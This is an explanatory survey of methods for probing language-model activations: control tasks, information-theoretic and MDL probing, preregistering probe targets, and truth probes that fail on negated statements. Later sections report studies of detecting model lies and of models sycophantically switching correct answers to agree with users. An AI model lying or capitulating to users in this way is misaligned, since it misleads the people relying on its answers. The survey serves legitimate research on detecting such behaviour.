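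Comparing a probe with a separate baseline can also hide information that a layer adds. Suppose word identity alone scores 80%, and a deep layer that has discarded some word identity but added context scores 78%. This comparison makes the layer look useless, even if a probe that receives both scores 90%, ten points more than word identity alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this difference by training one probe on the baseline with zeros in place of the layer's activations, and another on the baseline and the activations together.

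Garg applied this to Othello, giving the baseline linear probe a record of who placed each disc and when. With the black-and-white labels, adding the network's activations changed the probe's accuracy from 76.8% to 76.7%. With "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.9%. The change from adding activations is a better measure of what the relabeling revealed than the raw gain, because the probes with and without activations both have the record of moves.

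### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind selectivity. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information the activations R contain about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average log loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Restricting the probe to make it more selective therefore only worsens the estimate. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy".

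Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, the activations contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence itself if no two sentences produce identical activations. The Stanford NLP blog post has a good reply, that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images just because somebody can train a classifier on its photographs. In Othello, if the activations preserve the moves, they contain full information about both sets of labels. By this measure the relabeling changed nothing, yet the linear probe's accuracy rose by nearly 25 points. The rise reflects a change in how easily the probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that ease of extraction needs a formal definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020), a follow-up, treats accuracy and simplicity as two goals to trade off.

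Their replacement for a control task, the control function, is still useful. It discards part of the representation, for instance everything except the word's identity, and measures how much information is lost. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech than this control in only five of eleven languages. But the estimate compares the losses of two probes, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that its error is small when both probes come about equally close to the best possible prediction. A researcher can't assume this after a relabeling.

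*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection, since the same linear probe scores 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a change in either can affect it.

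Voita and Titov avoid choosing a probe size by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), they measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting the bits for both the probe and its errors. For 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels, sending them directly takes 1,000 bits. A probe that is right 90% of the time, and assigns its answers 90% probability, reduces this to about 469 bits plus the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises the labels takes too many bits to describe. They argue that their method therefore needs no tuning for selectivity, and they test it on a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

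Their description-length method could also be extended to penalize relabeling, by counting the bits the sender needs to say which recoding she used. Ten recodings, each usable in either direction, make 20 options, so identifying one takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. The lucky score of 55% on 400 reviews saves only 2.9 bits, which is less than the recoding adds, while a score of 75% would save 75 bits. This works only for recodings that the receiver can reverse, such as "mine" and "yours" when the receiver knows whose turn it is. Merging classes discards information, so the two messages are no longer comparable. A short message also doesn't rule out a confound, because sentence length can be used to compress the labels too.

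### A decodable direction may have no effect

These checks all concern what a probe can read from the activations. Aamir and Bin Adil also tested whether the network uses that information. For each question on which a model sometimes capitulated and sometimes held firm, they subtracted its average activations when it held firm from its average activations when it capitulated. They averaged these differences across questions to get a direction for capitulation. They scored the direction on held-out questions and compared the result with scores from shuffled labels. They then removed the direction from the activations at every layer in three models and counted how often the models still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

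| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Change in wrong switches, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions beat the shuffled labels, but ablation had a clear effect only in the last model. The failure in Llama is more convincing than the one in the smallest model, because the Llama interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points. The smallest model's interval includes a reduction that large, so Aamir and Bin Adil overstate the result when they say that its direction "does nothing". However, the Llama test has a flaw, because 13% of the model's answers fell into repetitive loops, equally often with and without ablation.

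Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether the model uses the probe's direction. Three models are too few to establish this, and the researchers postponed the ablation of a fourth, whose direction had also passed their preregistered threshold of 0.70. They used shuffled labels for comparison rather than a control task, but high selectivity wouldn't show that a model uses the direction either, because selectivity also measures only what a probe can decode.

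A network may still use a property even if ablating the property's direction doesn't change its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite work on a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove an important one. To test a revised target with ablation, a researcher could ablate the new direction, the old one and the direction for a placebo recoding, and compare how much each ablation changes the network's behaviour.

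## Fixing the revised target in writing before testing it

A confirmation set gives a fair test of a revised target only if the researcher stops revising the target before opening the set. She may think the target is final when she has not yet decided how to handle tied ratings or which baseline the probe must beat. Preregistration requires her to make these decisions and record them in a dated document before the test.

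*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists questions for registering experiments in natural language processing (NLP). The questions cover the hypotheses, measurements, parameter settings and data, and how the researcher will split and analyse the data. A probe's target needs more detail, because so much of the researcher's freedom is in choosing the labels.

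### A specimen registration

In this invented example, the researcher has 4,000 restaurant reviews, each by a different person about a different restaurant. She splits them as before, keeping 1,000 for confirmation. Her first probe, which separates four- and five-star reviews from the rest, scores 66% on the exploration set, where always answering "positive" scores 60%. She notices that some of its mistakes are four-star reviews that read like complaints, written by people who nearly always give five. She recodes each rating relative to the reviewer's own average. The new probe scores 74%, while always giving the most common answer scores 52%. Before opening the confirmation set, she registers the following.

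| Entry | What she registers |
|---|---|
| Property | Whether the reviewer liked the restaurant more than they usually like restaurants |
| Coding rule | Compare the star rating with the mean of all the reviewer's earlier ratings, without rounding. Higher is "better than usual" and lower is "worse than usual". |
| Borderline cases and exclusions | Leave out ratings equal to the mean and reviewers with fewer than five earlier ratings. Leave out nothing else. If fewer than 600 reviews remain, declare the data insufficient. |
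| Layer and probe | Layer 12 of 24, at the end of the review. A linear probe, already trained, with its weights attached. |
| Baselines | The commonest answer, and a linear classifier that sees only which words the review contains |
| Rival label | The star rating |
| Positive control | A linear probe at the same layer must detect whether a review mentions a price, with at least 90% accuracy. |
| Success | The probe beats the better baseline by at least five points, and the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero. Among four-star reviews alone, its 95% interval lies above 50%. |
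| Failure | If the positive control fails, the result is inconclusive. Otherwise, report that this probe did not recover the property at this layer, without claiming that the model lacks it. Test no further target on these reviews. |
| History | Four targets and 24 layers tried on the exploration set, with every score attached |

The four-star condition is meant to rule out the rival label, the star rating. A five-star rating is nearly always above the reviewer's average and a one-star rating nearly always below it, so a probe that reads only the stars could do well on the new target. Four-star reviews all have the same rating, so the rating can't help the probe predict the target among them.

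Suppose 200 four-star reviews remain after the exclusions, 120 better than usual and 80 worse. She averages the probe's accuracy on the two groups, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. The probe needs about 57% to pass. It will pass about four times in five if its true accuracy is 60%, but only about three times in ten if it is 55%. She should work this out before registering, because a failure means little if even a probe that tracks the target would probably have failed.

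### A vague version of the same plan

She could instead have registered this: "The model represents how positive a review is relative to the reviewer's usual rating. We will train probes on its activations and leave out unclear cases. We expect accuracy well above baseline on held-out reviews."

Her plan still leaves several choices open. "Usual" could mean the mean or the median, and it could cover all of the reviewer's ratings or only the earlier ones. She could drop ties or count them as "not better". She could require one, five or ten other ratings per reviewer. These choices alone give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 targets. With 24 layers and two possible baselines, 1,152 analyses fit the plan. Many would give similar scores, so the effective number of tries is much smaller, but she could still report the best one and truthfully call it preregistered. She could also decide afterwards how far "well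 above" is, and the plan doesn't commit her to any conclusion if the probe fails.

Even a careful registration can leave a term undefined. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, predicted that an edit to a language model's training data would damage one grammatical rule and leave unrelated abilities "within noise" of their earlier level. They defined "within noise" as within 0.05 only when they came to score the prediction. They set this threshold before computing the verdict, and the unrelated abilities all stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, so a stricter threshold would probably have given the same verdict.

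### Exploring first, registering second

It may seem odd to preregister a target that came from looking at data, but the *confirmation* data had no part in choosing it.

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) raise the problem of researchers registering hypotheses after seeing the data they will test them on. They imagine Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain lesions. He could form his hypotheses on one soldier, register them and test them on the other nine, or he could look at all ten before registering his hypotheses and then test them on the same data.

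He can test the revised hypothesis on the other nine soldiers, provided he also reports the hypotheses he dropped after seeing the first. Testing it on all ten isn't a valid test, regardless of when he registered it, because the first soldier had already shaped the hypothesis.

Public datasets complicate the timing of registration because they usually exist long before the study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues still think registration is worthwhile if the system's outputs and scores don't exist yet. They also recommend that researchers state how well they know the data and how much their own or other people's work with it shaped the hypothesis. A probe study can still be registered when the reviews and even their activations are already on disk, as long as nobody has scored a probe on the confirmation part of the data.

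A registration can also contain planned changes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants. It allows later stages to depend on earlier results if the researcher writes the rule beforehand. In the restaurant case, the rule might be: "If the positive control scores below 90% on the exploration set, add 2,000 training reviews and refit before opening the confirmation set." The template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during piloting. The "history" entry in the specimen serves the same purpose.

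### A registered test that failed

In a study of unchosen paths, Sion changed the probe's target before recording any activations, so the change could not have been made to improve the probe's score. The language model chooses between two routes through a small network of states, and the probe is meant to identify a state on the route the model rejects. The first target was the state at the end of that route. Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any route. Sion replaced it with the second state along the rejected route.

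Sion then generated two datasets of 4,800 worlds each, in 300 families of related worlds, one for development and one for the final test. On the development data, the best probe scored 0.030, compared with 0.156 for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. Sion could have changed the target or the probe again in response, but kept both and ran the registered test.

The rule required at least 180 usable pairs of worlds from at least 100 families. The probe had to beat each of four baselines, with every 95% interval above zero. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds, so random guessing among the six candidates would score 1/36, or 0.028. On 293 pairs from 200 families, the probe scored 0.020.

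| Baseline | Its score | Probe minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the prompt's word embeddings | 0.000 | +0.020 (+0.007 to +0.038) |
| Probe trained on shuffled targets, best of three | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to +0.020) |
| Text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Probes for the other states, then elimination | about 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to +0.020) |

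The first row shows why the registration should specify the baselines. The probe beat the baseline in that row by a statistically clear margin, and a researcher free to choose the comparison afterwards might have reported a success. Under the registered rule, Sion closed the hypothesis as not met, skipped the tests that depended on success, and barred the test set from being used to choose new methods.

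The registration was less useful for explaining the failure. Later exploratory work showed that the same kind of probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt, so it was unlikely to find an unchosen one. A positive control among the registered conditions would have revealed this before the test set was used. Sion added one to the redesigned experiment, requiring the probe to identify a state on the chosen route at least 80% of the time. The probe scored 39.9% at first, and Sion called that stage inconclusive. With more data and another layer, it reached 88.6%.

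The redesign also began with a faulty success rule. The correct answer switched between the two worlds of a pair, and the rule was based on an uninformed probe getting both right 25% of the time. But an uninformed probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds gets both right half the time. In a simulation, such a probe passed every time. Sion replaced the rule before recording the activations. Anyone registering a threshold can run the same check by applying the whole decision rule to simulated data with no effect.

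### Degrees of preregistration

Few studies are wholly registered or wholly exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests whether language models doing arithmetic compute intermediate values that they never write down. An appendix lists the status of every analysis. The main labels are listed below.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Merin froze the thresholds and the possible verdicts in a commit (a saved version of the project's files) before the run |
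| Post hoc, rule before running | The idea came after earlier results, but Merin wrote down how to read the outcome before seeing it |
| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data existed, but Merin had not frozen a registration |
| Pilot | Merin ran it to choose a design, with no decision rule |

For some entries, the notes matter as much as the "preregistered" label. In one registered study, the main margin was 0.118, below the threshold of 0.15, so the verdict was "unclear". After seeing this result, Merin set the threshold for the next study at 0.025. Word problems passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one. The second study used different controls, which may justify a different threshold, but a reader who saw only the label would not know that the threshold had been lowered after the first result.

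Merin also replaced a measure after it gave a poor result, which is close to relabeling a probe. The measure was supposed to detect whether the activations follow the operation in a problem, such as addition or subtraction. It failed a positive control in which the model was about to write the computed value. It failed because a probe could read almost any function of the two numbers at that point, so accuracy could not single out the right one. Merin switched to a measure based on shares of variance and set its threshold using 420 synthetic datasets without a computed value, then froze the measure and tried it on new controls.

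The new measure passed on one model. A second model solved only 78% of the problems, below the registered minimum of 80%, so its result didn't count. Merin then substituted a third model, which passed. Choosing a substitute after seeing a result is another researcher degree of freedom, but Merin had already frozen the measure, and the paper discloses the substitution. The measure gave no false positives on 420 fresh synthetic datasets and one on a later batch of 270.

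Registered code can also differ from the registered text. In another of Merin's analyses, the frozen code required 90% accuracy where the registration specified 50%, and Merin corrected it after the first run. Li and Sreedhar guarded against such errors in their main intervention experiment by writing a second scoring program from the registered text alone. The two programs had to produce matching output on made-up results before either was run on real ones.

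### Counting the predictions that failed

Li and Sreedhar study how a small language model learns to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and then, later in the same training run, goes back to "he". Most of their "probes" are test sentences rather than classifiers trained on activations, but their way of recording predictions and results would also suit a probing study. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a registered check on the measurement or the experiment had failed. They also registered seven results that would count against a whole claim, and two of these occurred.

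Li and Sreedhar score each prediction as they wrote it. They predicted that the rule for choosing "a" or "an" would survive in at least two of three runs when the training data contained about as much evidence against it as for it, but it survived in none. They think the result is still compatible with the broader pattern behind the prediction, but they count it as a failure. They also count as a failure a prediction that missed by 0.008.

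Researchers could hide failures by labeling them "unscoreable." Here the checks for that label were registered too, and they voided at least one result that appeared to match the prediction.

The ledger also contains a revised measure that hasn't been tested yet. Li and Sreedhar used the ratio of evidence for each rule to evidence for a competing habit to predict which rules a model would keep. Both ranking predictions failed. They then found that their registered counting method missed much of the evidence in web text, including every girl's name it was meant to count. With a simpler count, the two rules that collapsed were the only ones with ratios below one. They don't claim this as confirmation, and will test the new count on training runs that they had set aside and nobody has evaluated.

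### The argument over preregistration in language research

When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, they found only four that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a registration of their own. They recommend going further and using registered reports, where reviewers judge the plan before the study and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. Registration alone fixes a bad target in place without improving it, but such a review might have helped Sion, whose target turned out to be recoverable by elimination.

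Søgaard and colleagues present the debate over registration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart worries that registration would push students towards safe, confirmatory work. His example is a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, whose researchers could hardly have predicted which features of the languages would matter. Zeny answers that exploratory work need not be registered.

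In another of Socart's examples, Ann and Bob both expect one technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different one wins, and publishes that as if she had expected it. Bob keeps his hypothesis and tries new datasets until his favourite wins. Socart prefers Ann's behaviour, and Zeny replies that Ann could just call her finding exploratory. A researcher who isn't allowed to change her probe's target is tempted, like Bob, to keep trying new datasets, so a registration has to fix the dataset as well as the label.

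It is also hard to say when a hypothesis began. Søgaard and colleagues cite Rubin (2020), a critic of preregistration, on researchers who get a result and then find an earlier paper that predicted it. The restaurant researcher could cite Othello-GPT as her reason for trying relative labels, even if she read about it only after seeing the probe's mistakes. A dated note settles when the hypothesis was made. Olah's prediction about Othello-GPT has no such note, so readers know of it only at second hand.

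Rubin argues more broadly that open reporting can serve the same purpose as registration. If researchers explain their choices, share their data and code, and show how the conclusion holds up under other reasonable analyses, readers can judge the result without knowing what the researchers planned. Much of this argument is sound, because fresh data protect the test and a registration only gives readers evidence that the data were fresh. The Othello relabeling had no registration, but it is convincing because the gain was huge and other people could generate new games to check it.

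But open reporting works less well when the gain is small or new data are scarce. Vaccaro points out that shared code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show them what came before it. A full list of the targets a researcher tried would help, but it can't include the forking paths, meaning the choices she would have made if the data had been different. The researcher also can't show afterwards what score she would have accepted as a failure.

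Evidence on the effects of preregistration is limited. Vaccaro cites findings that preregistered studies in psychology and related fields report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration could explain this by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who choose to register may also differ in other ways. Søgaard and colleagues found little research on whether preregistration increases trust in science, and the one study they cite was too small to be conclusive.

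### Three practical objections

Interpretability researchers spend most of their time exploring, and they form few of their ideas before looking at a network. Gelman and Loken say much the same of their own applied work, in a passage that van Miltenburg and colleagues quote: "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time." This is a good argument against registering everything, but a much weaker one against registering the last step, once the researcher has a target she wants others to believe in. Nanda had to study Othello-GPT's neurons before he could propose the relative labels, but he could have registered them before training the first probe on them.

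Economists who use language models as experimental subjects have raised a second objection, asking what registration could add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because nothing else discourages a researcher from trying one version after another. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. Testing a probe is also quick. Sion's development run took about 35 minutes and the final evaluation 30 seconds. Writing the registration will often take longer than the test, but without it, a researcher who relabels ten times in an afternoon is unlikely to remember all ten attempts accurately.

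The third objection is that a registration can be false. Merin froze the plan in version-control software, as did Li and Sreedhar. Users of such software can give a commit any date, so publishing the files later doesn't prove when they were written. Sion acknowledges that the seal on the test set was procedural and would not have stopped an administrator from opening it. A public registry provides an independent date and can still keep the plan private. The Open Science Framework does so for up to four years, and AsPredicted does so indefinitely.

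Even an independent date shows only that the document existed by then. The researcher may already have run the test, or may have registered several versions and later revealed only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template includes a declaration that data collection has not begun, which makes a false registration an explicit lie but doesn't prevent one. It is safer to use data that did not exist on the registration date, such as the following month's reviews or Othello games generated from a random seed that someone else supplies afterwards.

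## A disputed relabeling: probes for truth and negated statements

Researchers have also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of detecting when a language model lies. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on simple sentences about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and the probes did well on topics missing from their training data. Other researchers then found that the probes failed on sentences containing "not". Researchers still disagree about what the probes had detected and what a better target would be.

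### The failure on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B, a language model with 60 layers. The probes were small neural networks that read the activations at the end of each statement. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on every topic except one, tested them on that one, and kept the best of ten. They then negated some test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracies in percent.

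| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after wider training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after wider training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

The wider training set also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. The probes still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that matches truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

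The results after wider training are weaker evidence for this than they look. For the test on negated facts, the training data contained about 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones. Negations made up only 3% of the examples, so a probe would be penalized little in training for getting them wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann list 11 labels that the probes might have learned instead of "true", including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". A probe that learned any of them would have scored well on the original data. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't test the labels separately, but their results are evidence against "true and contains no negation". A probe for that label would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. The actual scores on negated facts were as low as 37.3%, so the probes tended to label true statements false and false statements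 true.

They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels by requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation. At the last layer, the probe met this requirement by detecting the negation. Its average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55.2%.

### Adding a second direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested that a model might represent how closely two things are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements about cities and with falsehood in negated ones, because "Beijing is not in China" is false. Association doesn't help a probe trained on both kinds of statement, so Marks and Tegmark expected such a probe to transfer better. It did, mainly because it improved on negated statements about Spanish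 vocabulary.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into an equation. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for that set of statements. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, reverses under negation. Its label τ·p is the same kind of product as "mine" and "yours" in Othello, but here the activations also carry τ separately, so a linear probe can read truth directly.

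The equation explains why the earlier probes failed. In affirmative statements p is always 1, so true and false differ along t_A = t_G + t_P, and a simple probe will learn that sum. In negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. The probe's output for a negated statement, measured from the average, is therefore

τ·(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true statements above false ones. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true from false, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones. The last case would produce scores below 50%, like those on negated facts.

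This changes the original target. t_G keeps the label "true", but the claim now covers negated statements. The old probes are now described as detecting a mixture of truth and something that reverses under negation.

### Statements that separate the labels

Only some statements can distinguish truth from its rivals. The table shows how each label classifies five examples.

| Statement | True | Closely associated | Probable text | True and not negated | Commonly believed |
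|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | Usually no | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Usually yes | No | No |
| Bulls are enraged by the colour red | No | Yes | Usually yes | No | Yes |

All five labels agree on the first two rows, so more data of that kind cannot separate them. Negated statements separate truth from three of the other labels, but not from common belief. Separating truth from common belief requires a widespread misconception, such as the one about bulls, or a truth that few people believe.

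Marks and Tegmark most directly tested the idea that these probes detect probable text. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. They also built a dataset called "likely" from text that makes no factual claim, ending each passage with either the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were good at separating true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probability alone therefore can't explain why a probe succeeds on both affirmative and negated statements.

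The case against "probable text" is weaker when the question is which directions affect the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to a model's activations while it judged Spanish translations, and measured how far this pushed false statements towards the answer "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, directions computed as differences between class averages scored 0.58 when they came from cities, 0.81 from cities and their negations, and 0.68 from the "likely" data. The direction for probable text therefore did better than the one from affirmative statements about cities. In the opposite test, pushing true statements towards "false", it scored only 0.27, against 0.89 for cities and 0.95 for cities and their negations. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain its success, although they note that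 truth and probability nearly coincide for Spanish translations. Repeating the test on negated translations would separate the two.

### How well Bürger and colleagues tested their account

Some of the data that exposed the problem were also used to test the solution. Of the six negated topics, the negated facts came from Levinstein and Herrmann, and the negated cities and Spanish vocabulary came from Marks and Tegmark. Bürger and colleagues wrote the other three sets. For their main model, LLaMA3-8B, they chose the layer with the greatest separation between true and false statements across several datasets, and they had no confirmation set.

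They left each topic out of training in turn, in both its affirmative and negated versions. Their classifier, which combines t_G with a direction for whether a statement is negated, averaged 93.9% accuracy on the omitted topics. Plain logistic regression, trained on the same mixture of statements, averaged 94.6%. More varied training data were therefore enough to fix the original failure, and the two-direction account is better judged as an explanation than as a way to improve accuracy on new topics.

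The classifier had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material. It was better than logistic regression at judging statements joined by "and" or "or", without having trained on either kind. On 104 of the model's role-play replies, some truthful and some lies, it scored 93.8% against 79% for logistic regression. But these were only the replies that Bürger considered unambiguous after sorting all 208 by hand. He excluded 63 as unclassifiable, and the classifier scored 59% on 18 ambiguous lies. Over all 145 replies that he labelled as truthful or lies, its accuracy works out at about 88%.

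Most of the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, so a probe could have detected the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked for this using the honest replies in those scenarios and classified 82% of them correctly, but there were only six such replies.

The extra direction needs its own control because, within one topic, the equation can describe the average difference between true and false statements whatever the network does. Affirmative statements have one such difference and negated statements have another, and any two vectors can be written as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. The claim is testable only because the same two directions are supposed to work for every topic.

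They passed that test on topics left out of training, where t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. An arbitrary second direction would be unlikely to reverse so consistently. Bürger and colleagues also averaged the activations for true and false statements in each dataset, and found that two directions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variation, compared with only about 10% in the activations for individual statements.

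They don't report a control task or selectivity. They could add a simple placebo for the second direction by splitting each topic by something irrelevant, such as whether the sentence has an even number of letters, and fitting the same equation with that split in place of negation. The second direction should then be close to zero. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran a different check, training four types of probe on a network with random weights. The AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained network. This is good evidence that training produced the signal, but the check used a single topic, with about 50 test statements, and didn't test the second direction.

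Nobody preregistered a prediction. Marks and Tegmark state their expectation about mixed training before they report the test, but both appear in the same paper, after the activation plots that had suggested the idea. Publication does fix the method for later users, though. *Social Priors* (2026) applied Bürger and colleagues' estimator to 15 models and obtained AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 held-out statements, with a median of 0.96. At a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, the median model's probe recognised just half of the true ones. The high AUROCs support a general truth direction in many models, but a plain probe might have done as well.

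### A lasting structure or a passing stage

Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in six models and described this structure as universal. They studied one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements about cities.

In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative ones, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, meaning that it ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time. By the middle layers, it classified both kinds well. The strength of the two directions changed in step with this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the same layer number that Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about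 33%. In later layers, t_G explained the larger share and t_P's share declined.

The formula above predicts this pattern. It gives reversal while t_P is longer than t_G, failure when the two are equally long, and success once t_G is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

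Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a passing stage in the model's processing. Their results support the equation but make the choice of layer look much more important than it did in 2024. A researcher probing only layer 7 could have reported a feature that reverses under negation, while one probing only a later layer might have seen no need for a second direction. The evidence for a passing stage is limited to four models with at most 9 billion parameters and to negations about one topic.

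Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the model instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics, again at one layer per model. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as transfer. A probe performing at chance would pass on about half the topics, so four successes out of six are weak evidence. Six failures or six successes are stronger evidence, because each would happen by chance only about once in 64 tries if the topics were independent.

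These explanations are compatible. A less capable model might separate truth from association at a later layer, or might never separate them. Repeating Bao and colleagues' comparison at every layer would distinguish these two possibilities, which tests at a single layer can't do.

### One kind of truth or several

Even if negation is no longer a problem, the label "true" may still be too broad. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others.

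The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because true statements violated the user's expectation. With those reversed labels, a probe for factual truth should score close to 0 and a probe for meeting expectations should score close to 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

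A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. But a linear probe can also add up several narrow directions, one for each domain in its training data, and the sum may work on all of those domains. Training on every domain but one, then testing on the missing one, would help separate these explanations. In one such test, probes trained on four of the domains scored only 0.62 on agreeing with the user, which weakens the case for a general direction. The same test gave 0.74 on the model before it was trained as a chat assistant.

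Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along the directions they had found. The narrow directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while the general one made its performance slightly worse. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers. Marks and Tegmark's successful interventions don't settle this, because they moved a model between "true" and "false" only on Spanish translations.

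Other papers divide the target further. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed to transfer to new tasks, and that transfer was better between tasks with more similar probes. Poulis and colleagues point out that such work usually tests whether the model's own answer is correct, which is a different target from whether a given statement is true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on sentences written by a language model, and found its accuracy too low for practical use. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) questions whether truth and falsehood are opposites. Across 16 models, the direction for "is true" was not simply the reverse of the direction for "is false", so a target with only two classes may leave something out.

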